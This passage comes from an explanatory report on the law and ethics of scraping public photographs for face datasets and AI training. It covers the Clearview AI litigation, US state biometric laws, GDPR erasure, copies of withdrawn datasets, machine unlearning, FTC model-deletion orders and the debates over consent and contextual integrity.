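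The judges also accepted the equity stake, despite its uncertain value, because the likely alternative was bankruptcy, in which lenders would be paid before the class. The objectors complained that victims would profit from the continuing invasion of their privacy. Hamilton replied that the weight of this complaint depended on untested privacy claims. The objectors had identified no statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. But the court wanted the trial judge to look at Clearview's finances herself, because nobody had established what the revenue option was worth.

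The court rejected the way the parties had divided the money. Every dollar for Illinois reduced someone else's share, and each representative who approved the ratios belonged to one of the four favoured states. People with only the nationwide claim had no representative or lawyer of their own. Without separate representation, the court said, it could not tell whether the ten-to-one ratio was fair. It also called the replacement of all eight representatives a potential "red flag" and told the trial judge to examine it.

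The parties are therefore free to negotiate a quite different deal, or a similar one as long as the nationwide class gets its own representatives and lawyers. Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* reported that the case was returning to negotiation, and no new settlement appears to have been announced by early December. *Clay* has meanwhile reduced what the Illinois subclass could win at trial, which probably weakens its bargaining position.

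Other cases continue separately. Vermont refiled its consumer protection suit in April 2025, according to the Vermont Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Clark Refiles Lawsuit Against Clearview AI* (2025). Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reports that a California case brought by activists is set for trial on 1 March 2027 and would be the first against Clearview to go before a jury.

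### Public photographs in Texas and California

Texas has had a biometric law since 2009. A company that captures face geometry for a commercial purpose must tell the person and get consent, which need not be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Meta settled one such case for $1.4 billion in 2024.

HB 149, a 2025 law, changed these rules from January 2026. Under its new clause, the existence of someone's image on the internet does not by itself mean that they have been informed or have consented, unless they made the image public themselves. The friend's album would therefore not count as Ana's consent. A selfie on her own open page might, though the clause does not say so.

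HB 149 then removes much of this protection. The biometric law no longer applies to developing or training AI systems, unless someone uses or deploys the system to identify a specific individual. An image generator would normally be exempt. A face recognition model would probably lose the exemption once a customer used it to identify people, but it is less clear what happens while the developer is still training it. If a developer later puts the training data to another commercial use, the law's penalties and deletion rules apply again. Texas in effect draws the same line as the EU's ban on scraped databases, but is more generous to developers because Texas has no equivalent of the GDPR.

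California instead has a consumer privacy law that covers personal information in general. AB 2013 takes its definition of personal information from this law, so here too the friend's open album may fall outside the rules, while a template computed from it without Ana's knowledge does not. The protection is weaker than in Illinois because companies generally do not need consent first, though Californians can ask larger companies what information they hold about them, have some of it deleted and restrict certain uses.

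| | Illinois | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before computing a template | Yes, in writing | Yes | Generally no |
| Does a friend's public post count as Ana's consent? | No | No | Consent is not generally required |
| Exemption for AI training | None | Yes, unless the system is used to identify a specific person | None |
| Who can sue | The person pictured | The attorney general | Mainly public authorities |

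These laws change behaviour to some extent. Hamilton notes that Clearview extended its opt-out programme to California and Virginia when new privacy laws required it, but had not done so for New York, where a biometric bill had passed only the state senate.

### OkCupid's photographs

The Federal Trade Commission has no face-scan statute to enforce, so it relies on its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photographs to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The commission alleged that this violated OkCupid's own privacy policy, and in March 2026 it settled with OkCupid and its owner, Match Group. The settlement bars the companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data.

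Users have a strong complaint in such a case because the site made them a promise. The same argument is much harder to use against a scraper, which has promised nothing to anyone. The commission also generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, although it can demand other remedies, as it did with the photo app Everalbum.

### Is copying public faces protected speech?

Clearview's most ambitious defence is that consent laws violate its freedom of expression. It collects public pictures, analyses them and tells its customers what it found. In a 2011 case about data on doctors' prescriptions, the US Supreme Court held that creating and sharing information is speech under the First Amendment. Clearview argues that if a journalist may collect public photographs and publish conclusions about them, a search engine may too.

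The ACLU's lawsuit in Illinois tested this in 2021. Judge Pamela Meyerson accepted that computing face templates involved some speech, but treated BIPA as a rule about conduct that restricts speech only incidentally. Such a rule is valid if it serves an important public interest without restricting more speech than necessary. She found that BIPA met this test and refused to dismiss the case. Judge Coleman reached a similar result in the class action the following year.

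This seems right for a law like BIPA. Clearview could still copy the pictures, publish them and write about the people in them, because the Act restricts only measuring faces without consent. The defence would be stronger against a law that banned copying public photographs.

No higher court in Illinois ruled on the question, because Clearview settled with the ACLU in May 2022. Besides accepting the nationwide limit on private customers, Clearview agreed not to serve Illinois police or other state and local agencies for five years, until 2027. In the California case going to a jury trial, an appeals court rejected Clearview's free speech argument for stopping the lawsuit.

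### The Canadian rulings

Canada has gone further in deciding whether Clearview broke the law. In February 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and those of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec jointly found that it had, and recommended that it stop collecting Canadians' faces and delete those it held. The three provincial commissioners then issued binding orders. Clearview challenged all of them, arguing that it had left Canada in July 2020.

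Clearview AI has now lost in all three provinces. British Columbia's Court of Appeal dismissed its case on 18 February 2026, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Clearview AI Breached BC Privacy Law, Appeal Court Holds*. The judges found a real and substantial connection between the province and Clearview's online activities, and accepted the commissioner's view that pictures on social media were not "publicly available" in the legal sense (summarised in Mondaq's *Clearview AI Inc v British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*). The Court of Quebec also confirmed this year that provincial law applied.

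Alberta's courts took the free expression argument most seriously. The province's privacy law lets companies use publicly available information without consent, but the commissioner read this exception as covering publications such as books, magazines and newspapers, and not social media. In May 2025 Justice Feasby held that Clearview's scraping was protected expression because it was part of conveying information to customers. He found that requiring consent with such a narrow exception unjustifiably limited free expression, as Blakes explains in *Alberta Court Expands Scope of the Publicly Available Exception to Consent Requirement*. One difficulty was that the rule would also apply to ordinary search engines, the same problem that led the EDPB to borrow from the Google ruling.

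Clearview still lost because Alberta's law also requires a reasonable purpose, whether or not the information is public. The judge upheld the commissioner's finding that Clearview had none. Dentons noted at the time that companies might gain more access to what people post themselves, but would still need a reasonable purpose.

On 4 December 2026 the Alberta Court of Appeal upheld the finding that Clearview had broken the law. The court reasoned that the company had sold its service in the province before July 2020 and had built its business in a way that made collecting Albertans' faces unavoidable (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*). Clearview could still ask the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case.

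The second of those reasons is nearly the reverse of the one that led the court to rule for Microsoft. In the Seattle case, the plaintiffs' home counted for little because the company had acted elsewhere, whereas Clearview came under Alberta's law partly because it had collected faces from everywhere, including those of people living in Alberta. That approach suits scraping much better, although a company that has never sold anything in Alberta could argue that the ruling depends on Clearview's earlier business there.

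## Whether a face can be removed from datasets and models

Ana may care less about damages than about having her picture removed. It can remain in four places: the web page it came from, the dataset a collector built, the copies and new datasets other people made from that dataset, and any model trained on the picture. Her chance of removing it is best for the web page and worst for a model.

### The rights to erasure and objection

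Article 17 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) lists six grounds on which people can have their data erased. Ana could use two of them, by arguing that the controller processed her data unlawfully or that she has objected and the controller has no overriding reason to continue processing it.

Article 21 lets Ana object, for reasons relating to her particular situation, when a company relies on legitimate interest to use her data. The company must then stop, unless it needs the data for legal claims or demonstrates compelling grounds that override her interests. Someone hiding from a violent former partner has a clear case. The case is weaker for someone who simply dislikes having their face used, but the company must still justify a refusal.

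In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) suggests that developers go further than the law requires. They could accept objections without asking for reasons, erase data even when none of the GDPR's six grounds for erasure applies, and wait between collecting a dataset and training on it so that people have time to exercise their rights. These measures can help a developer pass the balancing test for legitimate interest.

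Research is exempt from erasure only if erasing the data would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one of the 672,057 folders in MegaFace 2 would do neither. Losing a few faces would hardly change a test score, so results would still be roughly comparable even if laboratories did not all test on identical pictures.

### The page and the original dataset

Ana's easiest step is to ask her friend to delete the album. The friend might be legally required to, because the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities does not cover pictures that anyone on the internet can see.

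Deleting the album also means that anyone who later tries to download the picture through a dataset of links, such as LAION's, will get an error. It does not affect copies that developers have already downloaded. Before deleting the album, Ana should save the picture and its web address, because she may need them to show a dataset's maker which entry is hers.

If a person supplies the web address of her photo, a dataset maker that publishes a list of image links can delete that row, and one that stores faces in folders may be able to find hers. Without the address, the maker can often refuse her request under Article 11 of the GDPR because it cannot identify her.

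### Copies of withdrawn datasets

Erasing Ana from the original dataset does not remove her from the copies. Much of a collection can survive even after its makers withdraw it entirely, as three cases show.

Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M in April 2019, days after a second critical report about it, and told a journalist that "the research challenge is over". The University of Washington also stopped distributing MegaFace. Duke University researchers built Duke MTMC, a dataset for tracking people from one camera to another, by filming students walking around the campus rather than by scraping. They withdrew it between April and June 2019 (accounts differ on the month), and one of them apologised for filming outdoors and releasing the footage without protections, contrary to what the university's ethics board had approved.

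*An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) examined 14 image datasets of people that were either widely used or publicly criticised, and 11 were already offline. It also notes that companies had obtained the MegaFace dataset, although 69% of its images had licences forbidding commercial use.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured the effects of withdrawing MS-Celeb-1M and Duke MTMC. They listed the datasets and models that other people had made from each one, searched Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for papers citing any of them, and sampled about 20%. One of the researchers read each sampled paper to see whether it had used the data. The study covered 946 papers, including those for a third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, which remained available.

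| | MS-Celeb-1M | Duke MTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or something made from it | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020, after the withdrawal | 54 | 73 |
| Copies of the original still online | Academic Torrents and Archive.org | None found |
| Derived datasets still online with original images | 5 | 2 |
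| Code repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |

If the sample was representative, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M about 270 times in 2020 and Duke MTMC about 365 times. The true numbers are probably higher, because the team found derived datasets that were missing from its list. The study provides little information about companies, which rarely publish what they train on.

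Microsoft and Duke contributed to the problem by withdrawing the datasets without clearly telling researchers to stop using the data. Microsoft left only filler text on the dataset's website, which removed the licence that forbade commercial use and redistribution. Of 21 code repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, only three had kept the restriction to non-commercial research.

Peng and colleagues counted uses only up to 2020, but researchers were still using MegaFace and cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M in 2026, seven years after Microsoft withdrew the original MS-Celeb-1M.

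The GDPR partly addresses this problem. Under Article 17(2), a controller that has made data public and must erase them has to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. A university that kept a list of everyone who downloaded its dataset could email them all. Nobody keeps such a list for a file-sharing network, so Ana would have to find each holder and ask again. Withdrawing the dataset can make this harder, because she can no longer search the official version to learn whether she was in it.

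### Keeping a face out of the next scrape

If a company erases Ana's picture, its crawler may find another one on the running club's website the next day. To keep her pictures out of its data, the company needs some way to recognise her, and the methods that store the least about her are the least effective.

The EDPB suggests an opt-out list to which people add details that identify them on particular websites. This suits someone with an account, but Ana appears in photographs on other people's accounts. The company could instead store a code for a particular image, which would catch copies of the beach picture but not a new photograph. To catch new photographs, it has to keep a template of her face and compare it with the template of every face it collects. Ana would therefore have to let the company keep biometric data about her in order to opt out.

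Clearview's 2022 settlement with the ACLU required it to offer Illinois residents an online form where they could upload a photograph and have their face blocked from search results. To block photographs of that face that it collects later, Clearview must keep something to compare them with. If it erased both Matthias Marx's photograph and his template, as the Hamburg authority's view and Clearview's own promise implied, nothing would stop its crawlers from collecting his face again.

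Keeping the template is defensible if Ana has explicitly agreed to it and the company uses it only for blocking. Blocking can also tolerate more errors than a police search, because mistakes matter less. Suppose 10,000 people have opted out and the company collects 75 million new faces a day, the growth rate that the British tribunal heard for Clearview. The company would have to make 750 billion comparisons a day. At a false match rate of one in a million, it would wrongly discard about 750,000 strangers' faces a day, or 1% of those collected. The strangers lose nothing, so the company could set a low match threshold and miss fewer pictures of Ana.

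This works for Clearview only because it already measures everybody's face. The developer of an image generator may not compute face templates. To honour Ana's objection, it would have to start measuring every face it scrapes, including those of millions of people who never agreed. That would be biometric identification under Article 9. The developer would do better to blur all faces or leave them out.

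### Why a model cannot simply drop one person

A facial recognition database stores each person's template as a separate entry, so deleting the entry removes that person from the results. A trained model has no such entries. During training, the software shows the model a batch of pictures, slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, and repeats this with the next batch, so each adjustment depends on the ones before it.

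A model with only one number shows why this matters. The number starts at 0, and each picture moves it halfway towards that picture's value. Ana's picture has the value 8, Ben's 4 and Chloe's 6.

- With all three, the model goes from 0 to 4, stays at 4 and ends at 5.
- Without Ana, it goes from 0 to 2 and ends at 4.

Ana's picture moved the model by 4. But subtracting 4 from the finished model gives 1, not the 4 that training without her picture would have produced, because her picture also changed how far Ben's and Chloe's moved it. A real model has millions of numbers and is trained on the pictures many times in random order. According to *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision* (Shrishak, 2025), an expert report commissioned by the EDPB, nobody knows exactly how a given picture affects a large network, and even the best estimates take a lot of computation.

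Whether Ana has a right to removal from a model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB's 2024 opinion treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about people from it is insignificant, and a developer must show this. An image generator that reproduces a portrait repeated hundreds of times in its training data would not qualify as anonymous. Face recognition models are a less clear case, because they produce templates rather than pictures but perform slightly differently on people in their training data.

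Removal might also achieve less than Ana hopes, because recognition models usually work on people who weren't in their training data too. Even a model that kept no trace of her photos would probably still recognise her if someone put her photograph in a database.

### Retraining and machine unlearning

The reliable way to remove Ana's face from a model is to delete the model, take her pictures out of the training set and train again. Shrishak considers this effective but very expensive for large models. It is also impossible if the developer deleted the training set after training, which is otherwise good for privacy.

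Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining all of it. The best-known exact method, SISA, has to be set up before training. The developer splits the data into separate parts, called shards, trains a model on each and combines the models' answers. If a person's pictures are all in one shard, only the model trained on that shard needs retraining.

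With 100 shards, handling one request takes about a hundredth of the computation of full retraining. But 100 requests from people scattered at random would affect about 63 shards, so the savings shrink quickly unless the developer handles requests in batches. Each model also learns from far fewer people, which probably makes it less accurate. The method works better for a face recognition set, where each person's pictures are already in one folder, than for a general image collection, where Ana's pictures could be in any number of shards.

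Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. The developer might briefly train it to give wrong answers for the pictures it should forget, or change only the internal numbers that seem to matter most for them. Some methods for face recognition treat each person as a class. They add noise that makes the model as bad as possible at recognising the person to be forgotten, then repair its performance on everyone else. This suits a system that sorts faces into a fixed list of people, such as a company's employees. It is harder to apply to a general recognition model, because the developer discards the list of people after training.

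Researchers have retrained image generators to stop drawing a particular concept, such as an artist's style or a set of personal characteristics. Developers can also filter the output. Either method could stop a generator from drawing a famous actor when a user types the actor's name, but Ana's beach picture probably has no name attached that a user could type.

Shrishak also describes a compromise. The developer trains the model with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one picture can affect the model. The developer then deletes data whenever somebody asks, but replaces the model only periodically or after enough requests. This seems the most realistic arrangement for companies that already train new versions regularly, though Ana would have to wait for the next version.

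### Testing whether a model has forgotten

To judge whether pictures have been removed from a model, researchers usually check whether it now does badly on those pictures, whether it still does well on the rest, and whether a membership inference test can still detect that the deleted pictures were used in training. If the test does no better than chance, they count the removal as a success.

The third check is unreliable because the test may have been unable to detect the pictures even before removal. Even the best of the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 did little better than guessing on the model's original training data, so a developer who removed nothing could come close to passing.

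Inspecting a model's parameters does not settle whether a face has been removed from it. Shrishak cites work showing that training on completely different data can produce very similar models. Retraining on the same data can also give a different model each time, so there is no single correct model to compare with. A regulator who wants proof would therefore do better to examine the developer's records of what it trained on and when it retrained.

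Unlearning creates a privacy risk, because someone who can query the model before and after the change may be able to work out whose data the developer removed. It can also make the model less accurate for groups with few pictures in the dataset when some of their members' pictures are removed.

### What regulators can do about an unlawfully trained model

Regulators have stronger options than Ana and can use them without a request from her. EDPB Opinion 28/2024 lists fines, temporary limits on processing and erasure of the unlawful part of a dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, a regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, so the regulator has to consider the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the cost, and whether retraining would be enough.

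The opinion then considers how unlawful training affects what happens to the model afterwards, in three scenarios.

| Scenario | Consequence for later use |
|---|---|
| The developer uses a model that still contains personal data | The regulator decides case by case. The unlawful training counts against a developer that relies on legitimate interest |
| Another company uses such a model | It must have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach |
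| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The GDPR does not cover running the model, and the unlawful training does not make later processing unlawful |

In the second scenario, an airport that buys face recognition software cannot rely only on its supplier's declaration under the AI Act that the product complies with data protection law. The EDPB warns that the declaration may not be conclusive.

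The third scenario gives developers an incentive to scrape faces illegally, because a company could train on them, show that the model is anonymous and keep most of the benefit. Regulators can still penalise the original training and could in principle order the company to delete the model, but that order would be harder to justify if the model no longer contains anyone's data. Italian law is stricter, since it forbids using data processed in breach of data protection rules. The opinion covers only training without a legal basis, so it does not settle what happens if a developer's only failing was not telling people.

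The European orders against Clearview concern its database, but in the United States the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum to delete its face recognition models. Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. According to the FTC, the company turned on face recognition automatically for most users while telling them it was optional, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

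The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those pictures and any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a pro-business legal group, thought this was the first FTC settlement to require the deletion of models or algorithms as well as data. The World Privacy Forum noted that the order also covered face templates. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

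The wording requires deleting the whole model if any of the improperly obtained data went into it. This avoids the unlearning problem, because nobody has to work out how much one user's face contributed. The remedy is so severe, though, that regulators may hesitate to use it.

The FTC repeated this remedy in its 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which required the deletion of customers' photos and videos from a face recognition system and of any models derived from them, as the law firm Mintz (2024) reported. The FTC also used such remedies in settlements with Weight Watchers and Amazon, and they became common under Lina Khan, who chaired the commission until January 2025.

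The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may now be moving away from orders to delete data and algorithms, according to Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. In March, Commissioner Mark Meador described such deletion as among "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available. The same day, the FTC announced its settlement over OkCupid's photographs, which did not require anyone to delete data.

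## Ethical arguments about using public photographs

Collecting public photographs can be legal and still wrong the people in them. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) advises developers to reconsider even data they may lawfully scrape, and to ask whether the people it represents know that it is on the website. Someone may not know, for example, that a friend has posted an album with pictures of them.

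### Consent

The simplest objection is that nobody asked the people involved for permission. Ana's friend posted the album to show people a holiday, which is not the same as agreeing to help train a system that recognises faces. Ana and the stranger eating an ice cream behind her did not post it. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* points out that even a person who agrees to be in a dataset does not agree to every use of it.

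Asking people for permission makes it harder for researchers to get natural photographs, because people who know about the camera behave differently. Researchers who wanted unposed faces for UnConstrained College Students, a dataset from a university campus, advertised that they had photographed students from a distance without their knowledge.

The usual defence of using these photographs is that they were already public. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) even treats the Creative Commons licence on its Flickr photos of faces as informed consent, although the photographer grants that licence, not the people pictured.

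A better version of the defence is that anyone may look at an open album and learn from it, and software does the same on a larger scale. *Permission to Learn*, from the British think tank Onward, makes a similar argument about copyright, that training analyses public material without reproducing or replacing it. This answers a photographer who fears losing sales reasonably well, but it works less well for Ana, who has no sales to lose and objects to a company using her face to build its product. Software may also be able to pick her out of a million strangers afterwards, which a passer-by who glances at the album can't do.

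Another reply is that one picture barely matters. A model trained on two million people would be almost identical without Ana. This is surely true, but it is equally true of the other 1,999,999, and together they make the model work. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, note that separate acts of data collection seem to have small effects until someone combines them. If one face matters so little, the collector also loses little by leaving out a person who objects. That supports an opt-out more than a duty to ask everyone first, which would be far more expensive.

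### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech, has the best-known answer to the claim that anyone may use public pictures. Under her theory of contextual integrity, first set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004), privacy means that information moves in ways that suit the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. A client expects to learn a lawyer's qualifications, so the lawyer violates nobody's privacy by revealing them. A friend who repeats the details of someone's troubled marriage has done something wrong, even if the person shared them freely.

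To compare an old practice with a new one, Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five features. For the holiday photograph they might look like this:

| | The friend's album | A face training set |
|---|---|---|
| Who the information is about | Ana | Ana |
| Who sends it | Her friend | A scraper, then anyone who republishes the dataset |
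| Who receives it | Friends and the occasional Flickr visitor | Laboratories and companies she has never heard of |
| What kind of information it is | A picture of a day at the beach | A cropped face and a face template |
| On what terms | People look, and Ana can ask her friend to take it down | Software copies it in bulk, without notice, and nobody can recall the copies |

Only the first row stays the same, and the defence that the picture was public all along does not address the other four. Nissenbaum makes the same comparison for court records, which anyone could read on paper in a courthouse but which become something different when a court puts them online. Her lecture *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2025) uses Clearview AI as an example and compares the idea that people may do anything with unsecured data to taking things from an unlocked house.

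A practice that breaks with the old setting can still be acceptable, because some new practices are improvements. The next step in the theory is to judge whether the new flow of information serves wider moral and political values, or the purposes of the original setting. Nissenbaum lists trust, autonomy and stability as the values of home and social life. A recognition model seems unlikely to advance any of these for Ana, so its developer would have to appeal to a wider value, such as public safety or fairness.

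Critics say that the theory doesn't give definite answers. The sociologist James Rule doubts that conscientious people who apply it to the same facts would reach the same conclusion. The law professor Diamantis goes further in his 2025 article *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, arguing that courts would help data-hungry companies by adopting the theory. A judge would first have to choose an older setting to compare with the new one. Ana's lawyer would choose a family photo album, and the company's lawyers might choose a noticeboard in the town square. Companies have more money and go to court repeatedly, so Diamantis expects their comparisons to win over time. He concedes that every rival theory may be worse.

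This is a strong objection to contextual integrity as a legal test. It is a much weaker objection when researchers use the theory to think before building a dataset, since they face no opposing lawyer. A more general worry is that if scraping goes on long enough, people may come to see it as normal, and the theory would then give less reason to object to it. *Time to Face the Threat* raises a similar concern about consent, that people who accept one form of face recognition may passively accept more invasive ones. It concludes that intrusive identification by private companies needs to be banned outright.

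### Harms that need no identification

A dataset can hurt people who are never identified. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, included thousands of categories of people. In 2019 Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen trained a model on these categories and let visitors upload their own portraits. The model returned labels such as "rape suspect" and "alcoholic", and could label people of colour with racial slurs. The labels came from WordNet, an older database of English words. A group that included some of ImageNet's makers reviewed its 2,832 people categories and judged 1,593 of them (56%) potentially offensive.

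In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) audited ImageNet and Tiny Images, two image collections that took their labels from WordNet. Her audit led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images, whose 32-by-32-pixel pictures were too small for anyone to check by eye. She also examined misogynistic pictures in ImageNet and categories that contained infants.

Sexual pictures and pictures of children are the hardest cases for the argument that photographs may be used because they are public. The person in a sexual picture may never have agreed to its publication, and scraping spreads it further. Pictures of children are usually online because an adult posted them. LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material, which shows how bad the contents of an unexamined collection can be.

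Developers can reply that this is a reason to clean datasets, not to stop scraping, since they can delete insulting categories and filter out nudity. That is a good reply for a few thousand labels, which people can check, but nobody can look through billions of pictures, and filters miss some. Asking for consent would also help, since few people would agree to appear under "alcoholic". But consent would not help a stranger who gets the same label from the finished model because they look like the people in those pictures.

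### Harms to people outside the training set

A company could meet every demand of the consent objection by paying 100,000 volunteers, explaining the project and collecting signed forms, and then sell the model to a government that uses it to pick protesters out of a crowd. The model would work on the protesters even though none of them were in the training set. Dulhanty and Wong's test found only a small difference between how well a model identifies people it was trained on and people it was not.

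Consent doesn't answer this objection, because the harm falls on people other than the volunteers who sign. The volunteers also couldn't judge the risk to those people. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, criticises consent notices for assuming that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. Here, even the developer may not know who its customers will be. In a 2025 lecture, Nissenbaum describes consent as possibly "neither necessary nor sufficient".

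The opposing view is that a tool is not responsible for its misuse. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, made this argument about Clearview by asking what could be wrong with a service that catches criminals, when every tool can do harm. Anil Jain, a leading biometrics researcher, warned against letting bad actions "curtail scientific exchange", according to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*. Face recognition has good uses, such as finding missing people.

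Chelsea Barabas, then a researcher at MIT, disagreed, saying that designing a face recognition algorithm for medical research without considering how the police might use it was "being negligent", as ID Tech Wire reported in 2020. Her standard seems reasonable for foreseeable uses, and surveillance is a highly foreseeable one. The standard also applies beyond face datasets. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* observes that large vision models can count as face recognition tools, since many can name celebrities from their training data.

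Kyi and colleagues propose that a "consent assembly" of randomly chosen people hear from different sides, discuss a planned use of data and decide whether to allow it and on what terms. The assembly could consider people outside the dataset, whom individual consent forms leave out. But Ana could be outvoted on the use of her own face, and an assembly in Belgium could hardly represent protesters on another continent. Kyi and colleagues present the idea as speculative design and leave trials to later research.

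### Collecting more faces to make systems fairer

The best ethical argument for scraping faces is that leaving people out also harms them. A border gate trained mostly on lighter-skinned men is more likely to fail for darker-skinned women, and a false match in a police search can put an innocent person under suspicion. IBM said it made its Diversity in Faces dataset to advance the study of fairness and accuracy in face recognition. O'Reilly's *Changing contexts and intents* called this a noble goal, but noted that IBM hadn't asked the photographers or the people pictured for permission. Some of them later sued.

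*Saving Face* (2020), a paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues on auditing face recognition, points out that the groups a collector adds to improve accuracy carry more of the privacy risk. For example, if a hypothetical country has 50 million people, one million of them from a minority, and a collector wants a dataset of 500,000 people that is 20% minority, the dataset would include 10% of the minority but only about 0.8% of everyone else.

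- It needs 100,000 people from the minority, which is one in ten of them.
- It needs 400,000 from the other 49 million, which is about one in 120.

Each member of the minority is therefore about twelve times as likely to be in the dataset. If police already watch that minority more closely, a more accurate system may also make their lives worse. The programmer Nabil Hassein made this argument in a 2017 essay, *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*.

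Neither side is obviously right, because the same person can suffer from a false match and from a correct one. But the fairness argument justifies less collection than its supporters sometimes suppose. Measuring a system's errors takes far fewer faces than training it, and researchers could recruit those people and ask for their consent. Some collection is also unnecessary. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 200 datasets and found that researchers often didn't know what already existed. One set of faces with race labels was presented as only the second of its kind, when at least four others were available, including Diversity in Faces.

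### Why ethics boards let scraped images through

Universities have boards that review research on people before it starts. In the United States, federal rules require review when researchers interact with people or use identifiable private information about them, but exempt much research on publicly available information. A team that downloads public Flickr albums never interacts with the people in the photos, so a board could apply the rules correctly and find nothing to review.

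Some researchers use public photographs without seeking ethics approval. *Privacy-Aware Visual Language Models* (2024), a paper about protecting privacy, took pictures of people from Re-LAION-5B without review by an ethics board and without notifying the people pictured or getting their consent. Its documentation justifies this on the grounds that the images were already public and calls it "standard practice", though it also describes safeguards for sensitive data. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* marks ethics approval "not applicable".

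*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* urges review boards to re-examine their exemptions and the scraped datasets they have already approved, because the web holds so much identifying information, public or not. It also asks researchers to stop treating earlier papers as sufficient reason to train on scraped data. Other critics want journals to retract papers with questionable methods.

Closing the exemption makes sense, since whether a holiday picture is public is a poor guide to the risk once software can turn it into a face template. But the effect would be limited. Under US rules, boards are not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying research findings, so a board could ask how a team obtained Ana's picture but not consider what the police might do with the model. University boards also have no power over companies that collect faces privately.

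### What researchers and the public think

In 2020 the journal Nature surveyed 480 researchers in facial recognition, computer vision and AI, about two thirds of them from Europe and North America. Biometric Update and ID Tech Wire reported these results:

- 193 of them (40%) said researchers should get specific informed consent from the people in a face dataset, and nearly 20% would use any photo they found online.
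- 71% thought that research on vulnerable groups was or might be unethical, even with consent.
- Just under half wanted an ethics board to approve face recognition research, but far fewer were confident that boards could do the job well.
- More than 40% wanted a ban on real-time mass surveillance with face recognition.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and larger survey of AI researchers in general, with 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. It compares their answers about training data with an earlier British poll. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports another figure from the public.

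| AI companies should be able to train on | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| Any publicly available text or images | About 25% | 20% |
| Only material whose creator has given explicit permission | 47% in universities, 43% in industry | 37% |
| Don't know | 5% | 25% |

A larger share of university researchers than of the public wanted explicit permission, mostly because fewer researchers were undecided. Among people with an opinion, about half of each group wanted it. Only about 7.6% of the researchers invited took part, and they may have cared more about the issue than most. The question also asked about the *creator's* permission, so a respondent could insist on asking the photographer and have no view about asking the person pictured.

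Polls on face recognition suggest that people care who uses it and why. Revealing Reality's *ICO Biometrics Report*, a survey of 3,216 people in the UK in February 2025, found that 77% were comfortable with police using it on CCTV or social media footage to identify suspects. In the United States, only 37% approved of social media companies using it, according to Morning Consult (2025). In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 US adults, 77% opposed AI identifying private individuals in images without their consent, and 7% were in favour. These results fit Nissenbaum's theory fairly well, since people's views vary with who receives the information. But they concern the use of finished systems, and someone comfortable with police searching for a suspect might still object to their own face being used for training.

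## Limits proposed for collecting face data

Critics of bulk face collection have proposed that collectors remove or blur faces, obey websites that refuse scraping, pay volunteers, use computer-generated faces, or restrict how others may use a dataset. Researchers have tried all of these and found that each has drawbacks and fails in some cases.

### Filtering and blurring

A developer of a general image model does not need to know what particular people look like, so it can run a face detector over its collection and blur the faces, or leave those pictures out. The DataComp team chose blurring for CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned web images released in 2023. They ran a free detector called SCRFD and published the position of every face it found. The download script uses these positions to blur the faces unless the user turns blurring off.

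Models that learned to match pictures with captions did about as well with blurred faces as with visible ones. Blurring would probably do more harm to an image generator, which has to draw faces, and it would make the pictures useless for training face recognition. But publishing the positions of the faces also lets anyone who wants a face dataset find the faces and cut them out.

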